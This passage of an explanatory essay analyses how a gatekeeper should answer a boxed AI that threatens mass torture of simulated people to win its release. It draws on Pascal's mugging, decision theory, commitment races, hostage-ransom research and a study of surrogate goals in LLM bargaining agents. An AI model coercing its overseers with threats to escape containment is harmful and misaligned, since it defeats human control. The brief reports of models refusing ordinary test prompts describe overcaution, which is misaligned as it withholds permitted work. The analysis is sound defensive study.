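Pascal's first instinct was to trust the mugger less as the offers grew. If the gatekeeper's p − q falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, the AI gains nothing by threatening more people. For example, if he gives one chance in a billion to a threat against a million people, and one in a quadrillion to a threat against a trillion, the expected harm is a thousandth of a life in both cases.

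He should also avoid committing to a probability before he hears the claim. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares Pascal's mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins. Hardly anybody would agree to go first. Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he gives odds on any promise the mugger might make, and the mugger then chooses a promise large enough to outweigh those odds.

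Up to a point, a gatekeeper has good physical reasons to doubt a boxed AI's bigger claims more, since more victims need more computing. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Bostrom's mugger relies on magic for every reward, so Pascal's doubt is about the magic and needn't grow with the offer. An AI that had found some unknown way around the limits of its computer might likewise manage 10³⁰ victims as easily as 10²⁰. If the gatekeeper sees even one chance in 10²⁰ that the AI has made such a discovery and will use it only if he refuses, then a threat against more than 10²³ people outweighs his 1,000 lives.

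The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doubt that grows in proportion to the number of people threatened, and so exactly cancels the size of the threat. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls it a "leverage penalty". If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, then only about one person in N can be in that position. Anyone who seems to be in it should therefore start with a probability of no more than about one in N that they really are, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be.

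Giving a huge promise a tiny enough probability also makes a person impossible to persuade, whatever he sees. *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a badly dressed stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, and a listener who gives the offer a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100). The stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if his telling the truth made this sight 10^100 times as likely, the odds against him would hardly change, because dividing a number with 10^100 digits by 10^100 removes only about 100 of them.

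Without such a principle, the probabilities can look made up for the occasion. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal decides that a promise of x days of bliss has a probability of 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise. Pascal gives this only one chance in 10¹⁸, but with x at 100 the offer's expected value is still about 115,000 days. Pascal then switches to a formula in which the probability falls exponentially, and admits that his only reason is that it lets him keep his wallet.

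This may be less embarrassing for a gatekeeper facing an actual machine than it is for Pascal. The gatekeeper can base his probabilities on the machine's power supply and on what people know about computing, and he would have done so before anyone threatened him. His difficulty is the small probability he assigns to being wrong about all of it.

### When complying is just as dangerous

In their own answer, Hiller and Hasan point out that the mugger draws Pascal's attention to one fantastic possibility and leaves him to forget the others. A stranger in their dialogue suggests that if Pascal keeps his wallet, another visitor from the mugger's dimension might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan present this as a version of an old objection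 to Pascal's wager, that there might be a god who rewards unbelief.

For a threat, the corresponding possibility is that somebody will torture a quadrillion people because the gatekeeper complied. If the gatekeeper thinks this is exactly as likely as torture after a refusal, p and q are equal and only D matters, however large H is. He doesn't have to cap or ignore anything, or adopt a special formula, to get this result.

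The mugger objects that his word should count for something. Hiller and Hasan answer that his request may count against him, since someone who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would have little need to rob people of their wallets. If people with such powers were 1,000 times less likely than ordinary thieves to ask for a wallet, then Pascal should respond to the request by making his probability that the mugger has them about 1,000 times smaller.

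An enormous threat from a boxed AI is easier to doubt than a modest one. An AI that could torture a hundred people inside its computer might still need someone to open the door. But an AI that could torture a quadrillion people must have resources far beyond the box, so it would probably not have to ask a gatekeeper for its freedom.

The weak point is the claim that p and q are equal. If they differ by only one part in 10²⁰ and the AI threatens 10³⁰ people, the difference still amounts to ten billion lives. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal, in his position, has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. But this comes close to the reasoning that Weatherson criticised in Elga, because not knowing which of two probabilities is larger is different from having good reason to think them equal. Their approach also keeps ordinary expected value, so if the gatekeeper found a small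 reason to think that p was larger, a big enough number would oblige him to comply.

The gatekeeper can at least allow for mistakes in working out his expected utilities, as a friend advises Pascal to do in Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022). Suppose he calculates p − q as one in a billion, but knows that his calculations in such cases are typically off by about one in a million either way, and that before calculating he expected the true figure to be within about one in a billion of zero. If his errors and his expectations both follow bell curves, he should shrink his answer about a millionfold, to one in 10¹⁵. The AI would then have to threaten more than 10¹⁸ people instead of 10¹², but it can name the larger number just as easily.

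The gatekeeper's best protection is that the AI is probably more likely to carry out the torture if he releases it than if he refuses, because release would add to any unknown powers it already has. Suppose he puts the chance that it will torture a quadrillion people at two in a billion if he refuses and five in a billion if he complies. The expected toll is then two million people if he refuses and five million if he complies, plus the 1,000 from release. If the AI raises its threat to a quintillion people and his estimates stay the same, the gap in favour of refusing grows from about three million people to three billion.

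## Refusing all threats as a policy

A gatekeeper who recalculates whether to give in after every threat gives the AI a reason to keep making them, because a larger number or a cleverer story might eventually change his answer. If the AI expected him to refuse whatever it threatened, it would have less reason to make the first threat.

### When threats pay

Let G be what the threatener gains if the target yields, k what it loses by carrying out the threat, and y the probability that the target yields. If the threatener has committed itself to doing the harm after a refusal, it gains on average only if

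yG > (1 − y)k,

which is the same as

y > k/(G + k).

With G = 50 and k = 10, the limit is 10/60, or one in six. A target that yields less often than that makes threats unprofitable, so it can deter them without refusing every one.

This condition depends heavily on what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat, but the harm to the target doesn't appear in it. If an AI can torture people for only 0.1 in computing time, it gains on average from making threats as long as more than one target in 501 yields. Refusal therefore has to be almost universal to discourage such threats.

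A threatener who is bluffing will drop the threat after a refusal, so it loses nothing by trying. Refusing a bluff therefore doesn't discourage others, though the target loses nothing by it either. The target can discourage bluffs by punishing the threat itself. If the gatekeeper switches the AI off whenever he refuses a threat, the AI gains 50 when he yields and loses 100 when he doesn't. If he yields with probability y, the AI gains on average from bluffing only if 50y exceeds 100(1 − y), so he would have to yield more than two thirds of the time.

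The threatener often can't tell in advance which targets will yield. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 gatekeepers would always refuse and 200 would always yield. An AI that can't tell them apart gains 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average by threatening one, so it threatens them all, and the 800 suffer for refusing. If 40 more became refusers, the AI would lose 0.4 on average per threat and would leave everyone alone, including the 160 who would still yield. Each gatekeeper is therefore tempted to leave the refusing to others. A family whose child has been kidnapped has the same temptation, which is one reason governments try to set ransom policy for everyone.

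### Refusing before the threat arrives

A policy of refusal has the same weakness as a threat, which is that carrying it out may hurt the party that made it. When a committed threatener makes its demand, the target may lose 500 by refusing and only 50 by yielding, so a target that has sworn never to yield wants to break its word. It needs a commitment of its own, and it can use the same devices as a threatener, such as publicly staking something it would lose by yielding or giving an agent fixed instructions to refuse.

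Schelling thought the target's best defence was to do the forbidden thing before anyone could threaten to punish it. The threatener then has nothing left to prevent and, if it hasn't yet committed itself, no reason to retaliate. A target that can't act that fast can take a first step that commits it to finishing. If the threatener has only one large punishment, the target can also proceed in steps so small that none seems to justify using it.

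A target who can't comply is also protected, if the threatener knows it. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a recorded grade. Rotating watchmen, or pairing them at random, makes it harder to threaten any one of them. Trade negotiators instructed to discuss only cheese and cars can't respond to a threat about some other tariff. Similarly, a laboratory could give the person who talks to a boxed AI no power to release it. The AI would then have to reach someone who could, and the laboratory could block the AI's messages to those people.

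Schelling added that genuine obstinacy or disbelief may work better than pretence, because it is more convincing. But if the threatener is not discouraged and becomes committed, both sides lose, so the time to show disbelief is before that happens. At Lucasville the spokeswoman expressed disbelief after the prisoners had made their threat, which gave them a reason to prove that they meant it. Announcing a policy in advance avoids provoking captives in this way, because it implies nothing about whether any particular captive is bluffing.

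### Always pressing reset

In the discussion that followed Armstrong's puzzle, Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. He explained that an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would also know that threatening him was useless. He wasn't relying on pressing the button before the torture began, since the AI might already have tortured people.

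Two theories of rational choice differ on this answer. Under **causal decision theory**, people should choose the act that will cause the best results from now on. Pressing reset after the threat has arrived can't prevent the AI from having made it. Under **functional decision theory**, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper of that name, people should choose as if they were settling what their way of making decisions produces wherever it operates, including in any accurate model of them that a threatener has consulted. If refusing now means that the AI's model of the gatekeeper also refuses, then refusing is part of a policy that usually prevents the threat.

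Suppose an AI predicts gatekeepers correctly 99 percent of the time. It threatens only those it expects to yield, and it always carries out the threat if they refuse. A threatened gatekeeper loses 50 by yielding and 500 by refusing. Out of 100 gatekeepers who would refuse, the AI threatens one by mistake, for a total loss of 500. Out of 100 who would yield, it threatens 99, for a total loss of 4,950. Functional decision theory therefore favours refusing. A causal decision theorist who has just heard the threat yields, because refusing at that point means losing 500 instead of 50.

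The advantage of refusing depends on how well the AI predicts. At 90 percent accuracy, the refusers would lose 5,000 and the yielders 4,500. The break-even accuracy is 500/550, or about 91 percent, and it rises with the threatened harm. Refusing would still be the better policy at lower accuracies if the AI learned of the policy another way, such as from a public record of past refusals.

Critics can point to the one refuser in 100 whom the AI threatens by mistake. He gives up 450 for the sake of a policy that has already failed to protect him. A defender can answer that a disposition to refuse deters accurate predictors only if he would keep to it when threatened, because they would foresee him abandoning it. Causal decision theorists agree that a gatekeeper should bind himself beforehand if he can, since this causes fewer threats, but they disagree with the defender about what he should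 do if he is still free to yield when the threat comes.

The case of the boxed AI may not require settling this dispute. If switching off the machine prevents nearly all the torture, refusing is better even if only its future effects count. The theories differ only when the gatekeeper can't prevent the harm, for example because the AI already controls computers elsewhere.

### Telling a threat from an offer

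Someone who refuses every threat still wants to accept good bargains, so they need a way to tell the two apart. They can't rely on a proposal's wording, because "I will hurt you unless you pay" and "I will refrain from hurting you if you pay" describe the same deal.

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the result of refusing worse than this baseline, whereas an offer makes the result of accepting better. He noted that "expected" can mean either what people would predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

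Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the one that the recipient would prefer usually determines whether a proposal is a threat. The slave would rather have the life that morality requires, so he has received a threat. In another example, an addict's regular dealer refuses to sell him more drugs unless he beats somebody up. The addict prefers the predicted course, buying his drugs as usual, so this is also a threat.

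Nozick wanted to know when one person coerces another. A target who wants to discourage threats needs to compare the proposal with a different baseline, what the proposer would have done if certain that nobody would ever give in. Suppose a slave owner offers to stop beating a slave if the slave does what he asks. If he would have gone on with the beatings even if he knew that nobody would give in, refusing his proposal does not discourage them, however wicked the proposal is.

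The same test applies to an AI that is already torturing a billion people and offers to stop in exchange for a concession. If it began in order to get the concession, granting it rewards the AI and encourages others. If it began because it enjoys torture, the exchange is a trade that may benefit both sides. But an AI that wanted the concession would have good reason to claim that it enjoyed torture, so the gatekeeper would have to judge its motives from other evidence, such as whether it ever tortured anyone when nobody was there to grant a concession.

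Refusing all threats also means refusing some fair demands. A union that says it will hold a costly strike is making a threat by the definition used here, and an employer who refused every such threat would turn down fair wage claims along with greedy ones. Prisoners may threaten to riot over medicine that the law already entitles them to. A more sensible policy is to ignore the threat and grant whatever one would have granted if asked politely. Ohio's officials could defend some of their promises at Lucasville in this way, since they said that they should have been doing many of those things already. Prisoners might still gain by making threats under this policy if threats got them their due sooner than polite requests did, so a captor who wants fewer threats should also answer the polite requests.

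### Threateners who commit first

A threatener can try to defeat the policy by committing to threaten everyone, including people who have sworn to refuse. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about future consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other. The order that matters is the order in which they learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them.

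If two agents each commit without knowing what the other has committed to, both may be stuck with a disastrous outcome. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical account of a fair division.

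For example, suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of energy, of which B can use at most 50, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight although both meant to be fair.

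Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent AIs may not foresee the dangers of a commitment race, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do it before they have thought enough. He also thinks AIs could bind themselves far more firmly than people can, by altering their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

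A threatener that commits first must still meet the profit condition. It loses k every time it faces a target who will never yield, and it gains only if enough targets abandon their policy when they learn of the commitment. A target who makes exceptions for early committers therefore encourages early commitment. But a target who makes no exceptions will suffer the harm if the threatener really has bound itself, and neither side can be sure that the other won't give way at the last moment.

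### Mistakes and malice

Some people will threaten a target that always refuses, because they misjudge it or haven't heard of its policy. Suppose that 100 people consider threatening a target, which loses 50 each time it yields and 500 each time someone carries out a threat. If it always yields, all 100 threaten it and it loses 5,000. If it always refuses, and four people still threaten it and do the harm, it loses 2,000. If twelve do, it loses 6,000, which is more than it would have lost by yielding. The two policies are equally bad when ten people carry out their threats. In general, this happens when the fraction of possible threateners who do so is D/H, where D is the loss from yielding and H is the loss from the harm. The larger the harm is relative to the loss from yielding, the fewer such mistakes it takes to make refusal the worse policy.

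The target can reduce the damage from mistakes without giving in. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the threatener's commitment, since carrying out the threat now serves no purpose. This is hard to do without wrecking the threatener's reputation. The target might argue that its action wasn't quite what the threat forbade, or accept a vague account of what the threatener had promised to do. A warden who is determined never to free a prisoner can still help him back down with dignity.

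Refusal can't discourage someone who enjoys the harm. If they gain 5 from doing it, k is −5, and the threat benefits them even if nobody ever yields. Strictly, this is a warning, so the target has to go back to the compliance rule and consider that a cruel person's assurance is hard to trust.

A threatener may also gain from doing the harm if it wants later targets to believe its threats. One target's refusal does little to remove that gain if later targets are likely to yield.

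### When the hostage is valuable

The temptation to yield is clearest for governments that promise never to bargain with terrorists. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to study when a government would want to bind itself to such a promise. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that a hostage-taking will fail at the outset. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they capture someone, the government either concedes or refuses.

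The government doesn't know in advance how harmful a refusal will be, because it doesn't know who the hostages will be. If the terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing may be worse for the government than conceding, and it will regret its pledge. Economists call such a pledge **time-inconsistent**, because the choice that looks best in advance no longer looks best when hostages are taken. Terrorists who understand this will look for hostages whom the government can't bear to lose.

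Sandler and Arce give examples of governments that were willing to bargain despite having promised not to. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists took hostage at Maalot in 1974.

A government that sometimes breaks its pledge can still deter attacks by making captures difficult. Suppose terrorists have a 50 percent chance of capturing a hostage. They gain 100 if they capture one and the government concedes, lose 10 if it refuses, and lose 20 if they fail to capture anyone. They attack if they think the government is more than 27 percent likely to concede after a capture. If better protection cuts their chance of a capture to 20 percent, they attack only if they think a concession is more than 82 percent likely.

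Terrorists may also get something they want from a refusal, such as publicity or martyrdom. If they gain 30 from taking hostages even when the government concedes nothing, then with the original 50 percent chance of capturing hostages they gain 5 on average. Lapan and Sandler showed that a pledge works only if the terrorists believe it and want nothing except concessions, and if the government knows what it could lose by refusing and spends enough on protection to prevent captures. A government could strengthen its pledge with a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking it, but Sandler and Arce doubt that all these conditions hold in practice.

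The American policy began with a case described in RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014). Terrorists in Sudan were holding two American officials and a Belgian when the president, asked about the case, said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the broadcast and murdered all three men hours later. The president's answer then became general policy.

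### Whether paying ransom leads to more kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that concessions encourage kidnapping. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to change at particular dates. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

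Other researchers doubt that refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the Washington think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The United States and Britain refuse to pay, yet the study counted 225 American and 137 British hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians and 143 French. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. RAND had already found little correlation between policy and kidnappings in the 1970s.

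The national totals are weak evidence either way. The United States has about five times as many people as Italy, so a smaller share of Americans were taken. It would be better still to compare the totals with the number of each country's citizens who were living or working where kidnappers operate. Kidnappers may also seize whoever is within reach and find out their nationality afterwards. If so, one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens, much as one gatekeeper's refusal does little to protect that gatekeeper when an AI can't tell gatekeepers apart.

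Hostages do seem to fare much worse when their governments refuse captors' demands. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. These groups may also have had more reason to kill Americans for publicity, which could explain some of the gap.

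Combining the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of how many hostages each policy loses. If governments that refuse to pay face 100 kidnappings and get 30 percent of the hostages back, 70 never return. If paying raised the number of kidnappings to 187, in line with the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues, but brought 80 percent of the hostages home, about 37 would never return. On these figures, paying would lose fewer people than refusing unless kidnappings rose to at least 350.

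This doesn't settle the matter in favour of paying. The estimate of 87 percent doesn't measure what would happen if a refusing country changed its policy, and the calculation ignores both the suffering of the additional 87 captives and what kidnappers do with the money, although New America puts ransoms at no more than 4 percent of ISIS's income in 2014. Still, to justify refusal, a government has to show that ransoms encourage enough kidnapping to outweigh the harm to the hostages it abandons.

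The evidence also comes mostly from kidnappers who were still at large. HSToday, a security news site, points out that such kidnappers can kill a hostage and disappear, whereas hostage-takers surrounded by police can't. A prisoner who threatens his guards is more like the surrounded hostage-takers. Suppose he gains 50 if the guards yield, and the prospect of punishment raises his loss from 10 to 60 if he carries out the threat. The threat is then worth making only if they yield more than about 55 percent of the time. Captors who can punish therefore don't need to refuse nearly as consistently as governments dealing with kidnappers abroad.

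### Surrogate goals

A target who refuses all threats still suffers the full harm whenever deterrence fails. A **surrogate goal** is a way to redirect the threat to something the target does not value. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017 for people who let an AI bargain on their behalf. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a businessman whose AI makes decisions for him. His rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way as before. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same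 $100 she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no reason to object, since her prospects haven't changed, and Bob doesn't have to work out how likely she is to threaten him. But she has to believe that his AI really cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to switch to the new threat, because both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less likely to give in to the old threat.

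The researchers tested whether language models could react to the two kinds of threat in the same way. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the altered version, it threatens instead to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. If a model gave in to the threat of rumours 40 percent of the time, for example, the researchers wanted it to give in to the threat of burning money 40 percent of the time too.

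At the start, some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that produced more varied answers and told the models not to give in to pointless threats.

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In a third method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat in its place, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh session. The fresh session matters because a model that knew the threat was only to burn money might be less inclined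 to give in. Another version of this method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

They checked for side effects with another 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat. A model that had learned the wrong lesson might, for example, campaign against an artist who burned banknotes as a protest.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Typical change in other decisions about burning money |
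|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction, immediate answer | poor | over 10 percentage points |
| Simple instruction, with reasoning first | poor | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 points |
| Three steps | nearly as good | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on the models' scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple instruction made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't hurt GPT-4's scores. The results are weakened by GPT-3.5's frequent refusals to write out the ordinary threat, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

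The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may follow the simple instruction better. The experiments also didn't test whether threateners would believe in a surrogate goal or change their threats because of it. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real target might fight back, for instance by running advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

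A surrogate goal would do little for the guard of a boxed AI. An AI guard could learn to treat a threat to waste computing time as seriously as a threat to torture people, but it would still open the door just as often, and what the boxed AI might do once free is the greater danger. A guard that always refused would keep the door shut, but it couldn't steer the boxed AI towards the harmless threat, because neither threat would work on it.
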